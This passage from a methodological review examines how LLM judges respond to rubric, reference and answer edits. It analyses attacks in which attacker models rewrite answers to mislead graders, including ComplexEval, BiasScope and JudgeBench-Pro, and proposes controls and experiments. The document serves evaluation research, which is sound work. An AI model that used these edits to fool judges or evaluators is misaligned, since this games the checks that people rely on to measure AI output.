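An LLM judge's verdicts also vary between runs, so the tester would need more answers or repeated grading. The rewrites are unlikely to be too expensive, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

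Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE with one recipe per feature. The theorem covers average differences in score, but their skew measure counts only how often the exaggerated version wins. Suppose jargon always adds 0.1 points, and side changes add or subtract 0.5 with equal probability. The average difference is still 0.1, but the version with more jargon wins only half the time, rather than every time as it would without the side changes.

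RATE can't show whether a judge was biased on a particular answer, because the two rewrites of that answer may differ in their side changes, and these differences cancel only on average. In ten published examples from the vowel experiment, where the effect should be about zero, the differences in ArmoRM's score range from −0.002 to 0.007 and average 0.001. Someone who saw only the review with the 0.007 difference might conclude that ArmoRM scores reviews higher when they open with a vowel.

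## Changing the rubric or reference while the answer stays fixed

A tester who edits only the rubric or the reference can't accidentally improve the answer. But the edit can change the standard the answer has to meet, and the correct verdict may change with it.

Suppose a judge reads the answer "Yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide, which gets trapped in the stretchy gluten" and checks it against two rubric items, "names the gas" and "explains why the dough holds it". If the tester swaps the order of the items, both verdicts should stay the same. If the tester replaces the first item with "gives the chemical formula of the gas", the answer should fail that item.

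In general, let $V(x, A)$ be the verdict that answer $x$ deserves given auxiliary information $A$. If the tester replaces $A$ with $A'$ and the judge's first verdict was right, then

- a changed verdict is an error when $V(x, A) = V(x, A')$, and
- an unchanged verdict is an error when $V(x, A) \neq V(x, A')$.

Reordering the items or judging them in different groups clearly does not change $V$. Neither does changing how many of the worked examples in the judge's prompt end in "yes". *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested the effect of these examples on one judge. Skewing them towards "yes" inflated the measured accuracy of the same answers by 26.8 percentage points on one set of questions and 15.6 on another.

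Rewording is a less clear-cut test of bias. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tried a strict prompt that required an answer to satisfy each item explicitly and completely. When the judges checked records of coding agents' work, the prompt lowered Kimi K2.6's accuracy by 9.2 points and raised Qwen3.5-27B's by 11.8, measured against the same human labels. Kimi's drop could reflect a bias, but it may also have come from following an instruction to be stricter than the annotators.

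### Judging rubric items alone and together

A judge can check each rubric item in a separate call or go through the whole list in one. The second way is cheaper, and it should give the same verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests whether it does, and calls the differences rubric interference. The study compares verdicts on the same item and the same answer under four changes:

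- Expansion moves from judging the item alone to judging it with the full list.
- Subsetting compares a small group of items with a larger group that contains it.
- Reordering shuffles the list.
- Noise injection adds items that belong to other conversations.

The tests use answers from three datasets. HealthBench has medical conversations with 2 to 32 rubric items each, which the judge marks as met or not met. ResearchQA has scientific questions, and FLASK has general requests with three rubric items each. The judge gives numerical scores for both ResearchQA and FLASK.

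On HealthBench, only 36% of conversations kept all their verdicts when Qwen3-32B, the largest judge tested, judged the full list of rubric items at once instead of one at a time. One changed verdict is enough for a conversation to fail, and the judge gave the same verdict on 88.7% of items. If each verdict had that chance of staying the same, independently of the others, a nine-item list would stay unchanged about 34% of the time ($0.887^9$). Noise explains a small part of the changes, since the judges gave the same verdict on repeated runs at least 98% of the time, but roughly nine verdicts in a hundred still changed because of the other items.

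On HealthBench, adding a second item to the list causes most of the change in verdicts. Qwen3-32B agreed with its single-item verdicts 89.5% of the time for lists of two and 88.4% for lists of eight. On ResearchQA, agreement fell from 83.7% to 76.0% between the same list lengths.

Expanding a rubric changes both the items around a given item and the judge's workload. A judge with ten items to cover may write less about each, so some verdicts may change because its reasoning is less careful. Reordering avoids this problem because the items and the workload stay the same. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-32B gave the same score to only 74.0% of items after a shuffle, nearly as low as the 72.0% after expansion. No reasonable standard depends on the order of the list, so the shuffle result is the study's best evidence of a bias.

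### Training a judge to ignore the other items

The study reduces interference with a training method called SARA (Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment), which uses the judge's own single-item reasoning as the model to imitate:

1. The judge assesses the full list and writes a short analysis of each item.
2. A program splits the output into these separate analyses.
3. A slowly updated copy of the judge, which sees only one item, works out how likely it would have been to write each word of that item's analysis.
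4. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's.

The quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}$$

where the first term measures the difference in step 4. The second keeps the verdicts and layout close to what the copy would produce with the full list, and without it the judge soon stopped producing usable output. The table shows the percentage of items that got the same verdict alone and in the full list.

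| Judge | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after | ResearchQA, before | ResearchQA, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9 | 87.4 | 77.4 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 90.3 | 76.8 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 | 88.1 | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3 | 83.0 | 71.1 | 85.3 |

The gains on ResearchQA are large, but those on HealthBench are less certain because its test portion has only about 50 conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning on single-item verdicts made Qwen3-14B about as consistent on ResearchQA (90.9%), but moved its verdicts further from those of the untrained model.

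Consistency is only an improvement if the single-item verdicts were the better ones. The study acknowledges that related items may give a judge useful context, and its results offer some evidence that they sometimes do. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of HealthBench items when it judged them together and 72.9% when it judged them alone. Training lowered its agreement on items judged together to 73.1%. The two larger Qwen models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they judged items alone. But GPT-4.1 is another LLM judge, so agreement with it doesn't establish which verdicts were right.

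Human labels can show how the number of rubric items per call affects a judge's accuracy. Peng and colleagues had people label 2,458 pairs of an output and a rubric item, then tested six judges on a fifth of them with different numbers of items per call. For research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens (word pieces), judging several items together changed accuracy only slightly and sometimes improved it. For coding records, which average about 49,000 tokens, every judge lost accuracy with four or five items per call, often by ten points or more. Single-item calls therefore look safer for long material, but there is no strong reason to treat them as the correct standard for shorter answers.

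### Predicting verdicts without the answer

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Qwen2.5-7B judge answers from four small models on HealthBench, where clinicians wrote the rubrics. They then trained a classifier, a version of the medical language model PubMedBERT, to predict each verdict from only the text of the rubric item, not the answer. The main dataset has about 43,000 items.

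In the table, balanced accuracy averages the classifier's accuracy on items marked as met and its accuracy on items marked as not met, so always guessing the same verdict scores 50%. The comparison assumes the classifier's scores come from the main HealthBench set rather than the smaller, harder one.

| Model that wrote the answers | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner verdict | Classifier accuracy | Classifier balanced accuracy |
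| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 89.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama | 88.1% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| MedGemma | 83.4% | 88.6% | 86.7% |
| MedLlama | 78.3% | 90.0% | 88.1% |

For two of the four models, the classifier was less accurate than a constant guess, but its balanced accuracy was well above 50% for all four. Bagaria and colleagues report a similar pattern on ResearchRubrics, a set of about 2,500 items for judging research reports. Longer items and items containing "not" or "fail" were more likely to receive a negative verdict.

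The exact figures warrant some caution. Bagaria and colleagues report each score twice, once as an average over five rounds of cross-validation and once from a separate test set. All 20 pairs match to three decimal places, which would almost never happen with independent estimates.

Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the judge ignored the answers, because some rubric items are harder to satisfy than others. Suppose half the items are easy and 90% of answers meet them, while the other half are hard and only 10% do. A classifier that could recognize the hard items would have a balanced accuracy of 90%, even if every verdict came from a perfect judge. Training the same classifier on human verdicts for the same answers would be a useful control. If it predicted the judge's verdicts better than the human ones, the judge might be relying too much on the rubric's wording.

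Human labels may also be fairly predictable. Chen and colleagues found that scoring rules that did not measure the quality being judged could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

### Reversing a rubric item

Bagaria and colleagues recognized that difficulty could explain their result, so they also changed the rubric while keeping the answer fixed. They had Mistral-7B reverse one rubric item for each of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, then inspected its output. The judge's verdict changed for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

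This result may be less bad for the judge than it looks, because nearly all the unchanged verdicts marked both the original item and its reverse as not met. This happened for 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of Llama's. The judge marked both as met for only 0.8% of Gemma's answers and 3.1% of Llama's.

Two negative verdicts can both be right. For example, the reverse of "advises the patient to see a doctor today" could be "advises the patient not to see a doctor today", and an answer that never mentions doctors fails both. Two negative verdicts must include an error only if the new item is a strict negation, such as "does not advise the patient to see a doctor today". The researchers checked that the meaning was reversed, but don't report checking that the new items were strict negations. The rate of definite errors for Gemma's answers could therefore be as low as 0.8% or as high as 83.2%.

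The judge was probably weak in any case. In a separate test, it graded pairs of answers, one written to satisfy an item and one written to violate it. It graded both answers correctly in 37.7% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

### Good, wrong and irrelevant references

Changing the reference raises the same question about the standard, but when a problem has a definite answer, experts can tell which verdicts are correct. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers and grade language models' responses to them. They also corrected references in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark. Of its 40 GPT-4-written references for mathematics and reasoning, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

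They measured agreement between judges and experts with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the results depended heavily on the reference:

| Reference given to the judge | Agreement with experts (κ) |
| --- | --- |
| Written by a human expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
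| None | 0.46 |
| Expert's reference, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

Given margins of error of 0.06 to 0.08, an irrelevant reference was about as good as none, while a wrong one was clearly worse. A judge's own answer is a risky substitute for an expert's. GPT-4o scored only 0.16 for agreement with the experts on which of two responses was correct when it used its own answers as references for questions it had got wrong. With a human reference, even the small Qwen2.5-7B could judge better than GPT-4o did without one.

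These results matter for ComplexEval-Basic because its references came from DeepSeek-V3, and some may have been wrong. A judge that followed the wrong ones, as instructed, would have lost accuracy.

### When the judge knows that the reference is wrong

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 judges to grade answers to factual questions against a supplied reference, then replaced the reference with a false one. They count a judge as correct when it follows the false reference. In one example, the reference names Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, so the judge should pass "Bing Russell" and fail "Shere Khan".

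The table shows some results for one set of questions. Each false reference comes from another question, chosen at random from those with the same type of answer (for example, one person is replaced with another).

| Judge | True answer accepted, true reference | True answer rejected, false reference | False answer accepted, matching false reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
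| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 91.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.9% | 88.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 99.4% | 83.6% | 98.2% |

GPT-4o usually rejected both true answers that contradicted the reference and false answers that matched it. It mostly accepted only answers that both the reference and its own knowledge supported. When Lee and colleagues used a false reference that the judge believed, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared.

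Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its overall drop in accuracy from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason first increased the drop to 40.3 points with random references, but reduced it from 13.0 to 8.1 points when the false references were plausible. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't remove the problem. That is true of model size within some families, but GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points in any of their main tests.

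Krumdick and colleagues would credit a judge for not following a false reference, because they compare its verdicts with the truth, but Lee and colleagues count the same verdict as an error. Either choice is reasonable, depending on how the judge will be used. A judge grading answers about recent events should follow a reference that contradicts its outdated knowledge, while a judge working with unchecked references should detect errors in them. The tester has to decide what the judge should do before calling a changed verdict a bias.

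### Testing ComplexEval's claims with fixed answers

This design could test several of ComplexEval's claims without an attacker model editing the answer. For format bias, the judge could grade the same flawed proof against two versions of the official solution, one laid out like the proof and one laid out differently. If the judge missed the error more often when the layouts matched, the similarity would be the likely cause. Someone would still have to check that both versions of the solution were correct and equally clear, but one check would cover every proof graded against them.

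Solution fixation would be even easier to test. The judge could grade the same *valid* proof separately against two correct reference solutions, one that uses the proof's method and one that uses another. A lower score with the second would be direct evidence of the bias.

To test for criteria entanglement, the tester could keep one rubric item fixed and replace its neighbour with an item that the answer clearly fails. A halo effect should then lower the verdict on the fixed item. Rubric interference alone isn't evidence of a halo effect, because it can push verdicts apart. In one published example from FLASK, judging three items together raised the comprehension score from 3 to 4 and lowered the factual support score from 3 to 2.

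The same approach could help with ComplexEval-Basic's edited answers. The judge could grade each one against the DeepSeek-V3 reference that the attacker model copied from, and then against an equally good reference by a different writer. A real improvement in the answer should raise its score under both. If the score rose only under the DeepSeek-V3 reference, that would suggest the judge favours answers that resemble the reference it is given.

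The criteria loophole is harder to test this way. Adding the missing criterion to the rubric would close the loophole but also change what the answer has to do, so a lower score afterwards could be correct.

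## How instance-level and type-level attacks compare

The table lists the main tests that edit answers.

| Test | What the edit changes | Who devises the edit | How the researchers checked it | What they measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ComplexEval-Basic, reference edit (instance-level) | The weaker answer of a pair | GPT-4o-mini, separately for each answer | Limits in the prompt, no reported check | Accuracy with and without the reference |
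| ComplexEval-Advanced (type-level, with one exception) | A flawed proof, a story or a role-play dialogue | Researchers write a recipe per bias, DeepSeek-R1 carries it out | Limits in the prompt, no reported check | Attack success rate |
| CALM (type-level) | The answers or the judge's instructions | Researchers write a rule per bias, GPT-4-Turbo writes the new text | Five students reviewed three kinds of edit | Robustness rate and consistency rate |
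| JudgeBiasBench (type-level) | Both answers, a note beside them, or their order | Researchers write a rule per bias, Gemini 2.0 Flash does the rewriting | A model filtered the pairs and two students read 100 | Share of correct verdicts that become wrong |
| RATE (type-level) | One attribute, changed and then changed back | Researchers choose the attribute, GPT-4o rewrites | Reading samples, and comparing originals with reverted versions | Average difference in score |

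Only ComplexEval lets the attacker model decide what to change in each answer, and only in some of its attacks. In the other tests, the researchers chose the kind of change in advance. There is therefore much less evidence about instance-level attacks than about type-level ones. None of these studies ran both kinds of attack on the same answers for the same bias.

### What each attack estimates

Let $f_i(e)$ be the probability that a judge's verdict on answer $i$ changes after edit $e$. A type-level attack applies recipe $k$ to all $N$ answers, giving the edits $e_{ik}$. In an instance-level attack, the attacker model picks its own edit $a_i$ for each answer. The two attacks estimate

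$$T_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(e_{ik}), \qquad I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(a_i)$$

The judge's worst case is a different quantity:

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{e \in E_i} f_i(e)$$

where $E_i$ contains every edit of answer $i$ that the semantic constraints allow. If all the edits obey the constraints, neither $T_k$ nor $I$ can exceed $W$. But $I$ can be smaller than $T_k$, because a poor attacker model may make a useless change to an answer where the recipe would have worked. ComplexEval's attacker models edit each answer without seeing how the judge reacts, so $I$ depends on how well they guess and could be far below $W$.

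Searching for edits that work against one judge can bring the estimate closer to $W$, but the estimate is still only a lower bound. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks don't transfer readily to other judges.

The rate of biased verdicts in ordinary use also depends on how common the feature is, so none of these quantities measures that rate by itself. Suppose copying the reference's layout changes 20% of verdicts, but only one answer in 20 has that layout naturally. If the effect is the same for those answers, the bias changes about one verdict in 100.

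### An example with 100 proofs

Suppose a judge has found the error in each of 100 flawed proofs. A tester has it grade them again, first unedited and then after three different attacks.

| What the tester does | Verdicts that flip | Flips above rejudging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejudges the original proofs | 8 | |
| Gives every proof the reference's format | 14 | 6 |
| Presents every proof as using the reference's method | 22 | 14 |
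| Lets the attacker model choose the edit for each proof | 30 | 22 |

The instance-level attack exposes the most errors, with 22 extra flips against 14 for the method recipe and 6 for the format recipe. Adding the last two figures doesn't show that the recipes explain 20 of the 22, because the same proofs may have flipped under both. Together, the two recipes could have flipped as few as 22 different proofs or as many as 36.

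Even if we knew the overlap, we wouldn't know the causes. The attacker model may have misled the judge by copying the official solution's opening sentence into eight proofs. Neither recipe includes this change, so the type-level attacks would miss it. Or changing only a proof's format or only its method might not mislead the judge, while changing both would.

The tester could investigate the 30 flipped proofs by undoing one change at a time. If the judge finds the error again after the tester restores a proof's old layout, the new layout was probably necessary for the mistake. This method can miss causes when two changes are each enough to fool the judge, because undoing only one of them has no effect. The tester would also have to run the judge several times on each version to distinguish the effect of a change from random variation.

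With 100 proofs, some of these differences could be due to chance. If each condition used a separate sample, the standard error would be about 4.4 points for the 6-point format effect and about 6.2 points for the instance-level attack's 8-point lead over the method edit. Using the same proofs in every condition usually reduces these errors, but how much depends on how often the same proof's verdict flips in both conditions being compared. If the rates were the same on 1,000 proofs, chance would be an unlikely explanation for either difference.

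### Averages that hide the effect

A type-level attack identifies a cause of score changes, but averaging those changes can cancel out opposite effects. Suppose a new layout raises a judge's score by one point on 40 stories, lowers it by one point on 40 others, and leaves 20 unchanged. RATE would report an average effect of zero. A robustness rate would show that 80 scores changed but not in which direction, while ComplexEval's attack success rate would count only the 40 rises. Reporting rises and falls separately avoids the problem.

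The same thing can happen when a type covers several different edits. Chen and colleagues report that judges noticed a changed claim 31.9% of the time, averaged over seven kinds of change. Judges noticed 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may".

Chen and colleagues sort the seven kinds of edit into changes of scope (how many situations a claim covers) and changes of strength (how firmly it is stated). Judges detected 38.3% of the scope changes and 26.2% of the strength changes. But they detected 37.9% of the edits that removed a condition, which count as strength changes, a higher rate than for two of the four kinds of scope change. The grouping accounts for about 40% of the variation among the seven rates. A test that treated strength as a single type would therefore measure a real average effect but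 give a rather poor description of what the judge misses.

### Why ComplexEval doesn't settle which attack is stronger

ComplexEval's two tiers differ not only in the kind of attack but also in attacker model, tasks, data format and measure. A loss of 4.5 points of accuracy cannot be converted into an attack success rate.

The closest to a direct comparison is in role-play, where Li and colleagues used an instance-level attack for the criteria loophole and type-level attacks for the other biases. The attacker model, judges and success rule were the same. For both reasoning judges, the type-level solution fixation attack had an effect above the baseline at least twice that of the instance-level attack. However, the solution fixation edits drew on the novel's dialogue and the loophole edits on the rubric, so the larger effect may be due to DeepSeek-R1 having better material in the novel.

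A crossed experiment would vary these factors separately:

1. Take 200 flawed proofs in which experts have located the first error.
2. Have a weak and a strong attacker model each write five versions of every proof: a neutral rewording, one with the reference's format, one with its method, one with both, and one with whatever changes the model expects to work best.
3. In every version, keep the original lines up to and including the error, and apply the same limit on length.
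4. Have each judge grade every version with and without the official solution, and grade the originals twice in both conditions.

This produces 2,000 edited proofs and 4,800 verdicts per judge. The tester would compare every edit with the neutral rewording by the same attacker model. If, with both attacker models, freely chosen edits flipped more verdicts than the recipes did, the instance-level attack would be stronger on these proofs. If that happened only with the strong model, the attack's success would depend on the attacker's skill. Comparing verdicts with and without the official solution would show how much of the effect comes from giving the judge that solution.

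Counting a proof as exposed if any of several recipes flips its verdict, then comparing the total with that of a single free edit, would be unfair because the recipes provide more chances for a flip. If rejudging flips 8% of verdicts, independently each time, about 15% of proofs would flip at least once in two attempts by chance, and about 22% in three. A fair comparison would allow as many free edits per proof as there are recipes.

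### BiasScope: from single mistakes to a type of bias

A tester can also use individual mistakes to decide which types to test. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated this. Their attacker model, Qwen2.5-72B, starts from a list of seven known biases and works in a loop:

1. It rewrites the worse answer in each pair from RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs with known preferences, to add a bias drawn at random from the list.
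2. The judge compares the answers and explains its choices. The program keeps only the mistakes.
3. The judge elaborates on its mistaken reasoning, which tends to bring out more errors.
4. The attacker model reads these explanations, names the biases it finds in them, and merges those that overlap.
5. For each new bias, it rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

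The loop runs up to four times. Step 4 works from single cases, like an instance-level attack, while step 5 is an ordinary type-level attack. One of the resulting types, "exact match bias", is a preference for answers that match the source or reference word for word. ComplexEval tests a similar preference as format bias.

Lai and colleagues ran BiasScope on seven small judges and found from 14 biases in Qwen3-8B to 48 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On average, the edits raised the error rate on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%.

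The rule in step 5 is very lenient because any rise counts. An edit with no real effect would pass about half the time. Two of Qwen3-8B's 14 biases passed with rises of only 0.4 and 0.8 points, while its error rate on the unedited pairs varied by 0.5 points between rounds. The other 12 rises ranged from 3.8 to 10.1 points and are harder to dismiss as noise. Some of the biases also look like duplicates, such as "educational value bias" and "educational bias".

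The 0.8-point rise, for "stereotype bias", also combines changes in opposite directions. Qwen3-8B's error rate rose by 4.1 points on code and 6.1 on reasoning, but fell by 1.4 on knowledge and 2.9 on mathematics. The four domains average only 155 pairs each, so chance could explain much of the variation between them.

A neutral rewording would have been a good control, because text by a 72-billion-parameter model may persuade a small judge regardless of the bias it contains. The same model also wrote the edits for these two weak biases, and those edits barely moved Qwen3-8B's error rate. This suggests that the model's rewriting alone isn't very persuasive, though it may have changed less in those answers than in the others.

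The loop can find only biases that show up in a judge's explanations. When Lai and colleagues started it with five social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes, it found almost no social biases. They suggest that social bias had little effect on the judges. In JudgeBiasBench, however, a prefix giving the author's gender reversed about a tenth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts. Chen and colleagues cite work in which judges followed cues about who wrote an answer without acknowledging them. The loop would be unlikely to find a bias like that.

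The number of biases found also depends on how much data is searched. One round found 12 biases in Mistral-7B using a quarter of another dataset, RM-Bench, and 27 using all of it. The attacker model matters too, since replacing GPT-OSS-20B with the larger GPT-OSS-120B raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate under attack from 47.7% to 53.8%. Each attacker had found its own set of biases, so the increase may not come only from better-written edits. It is still nearly as large as the average effect of the edits, which is a good reason not to compare ComplexEval's tiers without allowing for their different attacker models.

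### Length and changed answers

Some rewrites may have turned a wrong answer into a right one. Lai and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B check whether the two answers in each pair agreed, and found that they did in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. This increase of about two points is too small to explain the average rise in errors for any of the seven judges, but it is larger than the two smallest effects for Qwen3-8B. The check is more convincing for JudgeBench than it would be for stories because JudgeBench's labels are objective, so better prose doesn't make a wrong answer right.

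Lai and colleagues' check for length is less reassuring. They edited answers from RewardBench, cut them back to about their original length, and compared the judges' error rates.

| Version of the worse answer | Llama, error rate | Mistral, error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Rewritten with various biases | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| The same, cut to length | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Rewritten with length bias only | 58.5% | 65.7% |
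| The same, cut to length | 24.6% | 29.9% |

The paper concludes that length isn't the main cause, because the error rate stayed above its original level after length was cut. But the average increase in the error rate shrank from about 21 points to about 2, so roughly 90% of the effect disappeared.

Length may not explain all of that 90%, because cutting an answer can also remove its conclusion or the biased passage. After the cut, the answers with only length bias fooled the judges less often than the originals did, which suggests that cutting makes an answer less convincing. The answers with various biases still caused nearly 5 points more errors than those cut answers. So content probably has some effect, but this test can't show how much. A better control would have the attacker model stay within the original length from the start.

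Lai and colleagues also trained the same two judges on pairs in which the worse answer contained the biases they had found. The judges' overall error rates on RewardBench fell by about one point (from 14.3% to 13.3% for Mistral and from 21.5% to 20.3% for Llama), while training on the unedited pairs raised them. This suggests that the edited answers were useful for training, but any set of more persuasive wrong answers might have helped as much.

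### JudgeBench-Pro and the selection effect

Lai and colleagues then used the edits to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten biased versions of each of JudgeBench's 620 pairs, using biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They kept the 1,341 of these 6,200 versions that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly in both answer orders. Human annotators then removed 163 in which the two answers were equivalent, leaving 1,178.

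| Judge | Error rate, JudgeBench | Error rate, JudgeBench-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

Three of the five judges were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The average error rate rose by 25.9 points, nearly four times the average rise in BiasScope's main experiment. The two experiments used different judges and biases, and much of the increase could also come from choosing items that had already fooled a judge.

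Items that are hard for one judge tend to be hard for others, with or without an edit. Suppose Qwen3-32B gets 134 of the 620 original pairs (22%) wrong in both orders, whatever the edit. The ten versions of each pair would then give 1,340 failures, almost exactly the number that passed the filter, even though the edits had no effect. The edits probably did have some effect, given the results for the smaller judges, but the comparison with all 620 original pairs can't show how much.

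A fairer comparison would test the five judges on the unedited versions of the same pairs, counting each pair as often as it appears in JudgeBench-Pro. If GPT-4o got 65% of those wrong, the edits would account for about 10 points of the 38-point rise in its error rate, and the choice of difficult pairs would account for the rest.

Selecting the items that judges get wrong also selects faulty edits. If an edit accidentally corrects the wrong answer, a judge can reasonably choose it, and the filter will count that choice as a mistake. Annotators removed 12% of the filtered items because their answers were equivalent, while GPT-OSS-120B had found equivalent answers in 8.5% of rewritten pairs in general. The two checks weren't identical, but a higher rate after filtering is expected. Human review is therefore especially important for a benchmark built this way. The four annotators agreed closely,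 but for unclear items they also relied on a consensus of models that included DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, two of the judges tested later.

The filter may also be unfair to judges that share Qwen3-32B's weaknesses. A judge with different weaknesses would look more robust on these items, even if it did just as badly on all 6,200. Still, the five judges rank almost the same on JudgeBench-Pro as on JudgeBench, with only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 swapping places. JudgeBench-Pro is a good source of difficult examples, but its error rates don't estimate how often these biases mislead a judge.

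### Edits that should change the verdict

A judge that gives every answer the same score would pass every instance-level or type-level test that uses harmless edits, so a tester also needs edits that should change the score.

Chen and colleagues use two rates. $S$ is the share of verdicts that stay the same after harmless edits, and $R$ is the share that change after edits that alter the correct verdict. A judge that always gives the same verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Averaging the rates into a single score would give both judges 0.5.

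Someone who tested the judges only with harmless edits would have preferred Llama 4 Scout to Claude Haiku 4.5. Llama kept 97.9% of its verdicts after those edits, tied for the best of the seven judges, while Claude kept 91.7%. But Llama detected only 9.3% of the changed claims, and Claude detected 56.1%. Llama's average across the two measures was 0.536, barely better than the 0.5 that a judge would score by always giving the same verdict.

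*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) puts both kinds of test into an open-source tool. The tool's harmless edits change an answer's spacing, wording or length. Its label-flip test keeps the answer on the same topic but rewrites it to clearly break the rubric or otherwise reverse the correct label. For records of AI agents at work, one edit introduces a violation of the rubric and another makes the record satisfy it.

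The agent tests used 16 good records and 16 violations from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly classified 15 of the good records but only 11 of the violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified 12 good records and 14 violations. Opus was apparently too lenient and Gemini too strict, which a test with only one kind of record would have missed. These results are preliminary, and a difference of three or four records could easily be chance.

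Edits that should change the verdict need checking as much as harmless ones do. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records edited to introduce violations, but only two of those edited to satisfy the rubric. The violations needed more correction partly because the safety training of the attacker model, GPT-4o, interfered.

The tool's other tests used only ten items per benchmark, and Dev and colleagues scored the judges by whether they gave the expected verdict rather than whether they repeated their earlier one. An advantage of this scoring is that a judge that always gives the same verdict would fail many of the tests. But a judge that gives an essay the wrong grade both before and after a change in spacing also fails, even though the spacing had no effect. The low scores on PERSUADE, where judges grade student essays from 1 to 6, may therefore partly reflect ordinary grading errors.

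Another problem with the length test is that the longer version may contain additional explanation. For 67.4% of the first 46 scientific claims that Chen and colleagues padded, most annotators thought the meaning had changed. Phrases such as "as is well known" had added assertions that the evidence didn't support. Chen and colleagues eventually dropped padding from their set of harmless edits.

### Stable verdicts and correct verdicts

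A judge can respond to the right edits and still misjudge the original answers, so its accuracy needs a separate test. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measures accuracy and resistance to bias as separate parts of reliability.

Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable of their judges, was also one of the least accurate. Its agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench was the third lowest of 21 judges, with a Cohen's κ of 0.289. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 0.875.

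A judge's stability on one set of items is also weak evidence of its stability on another. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench. It ranked fifth for agreement with the labels on MT-Bench, which tests human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, so harder items don't make every judge less consistent.

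Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because they may share the same bias. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to estimate when a panel's majority verdict on a single item is likely to be wrong, without using the correct label. (They call this "instance-level reliability", which has nothing to do with instance-level attacks.) Their risk score is

$$\mathrm{SCUR} = 1 - \left[(1 - z^U)(1 - z^C)(1 - z^S)\right]^{1/3}$$

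Each $z$ is a percentile between 0 and 1, relative to other items. $z^U$ is high when the panel as a whole is undecided, and $z^C$ is high when individual judges are unsure or their verdicts differ from those predicted from the rest of the panel. $z^S$ is high when verdicts are sensitive to the order of the answers or the wording of the rubric, with the content of the answers unchanged.

In one example from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, every judge on the panel chose answer A, but the human label was B. The panel's uncertainty was unremarkable ($z^U = 0.652$, $z^C = 0.482$), but its sensitivity to answer order was among the highest in the dataset ($z^S$ rounds to 1.000). This raised the risk score to 0.967 and marked the item for human review, even though the judges' votes were unanimous.

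On Chatbot Arena, the panel's verdict differed from the human label on 34.3% of items. It differed on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores, compared with 22.9% of the least uncertain half when Ba and colleagues ranked items by the uncertainty of the panel's average prediction. Sensitivity to perturbations may explain only part of the risk score's advantage, since the score also beat the uncertainty ranking on two benchmarks where $z^S$ wasn't available. Some of the human labels are probably debatable, but the panel differed from them on nearly a fifth of its lowest-risk verdicts, so its verdicts can clearly be stable and wrong.
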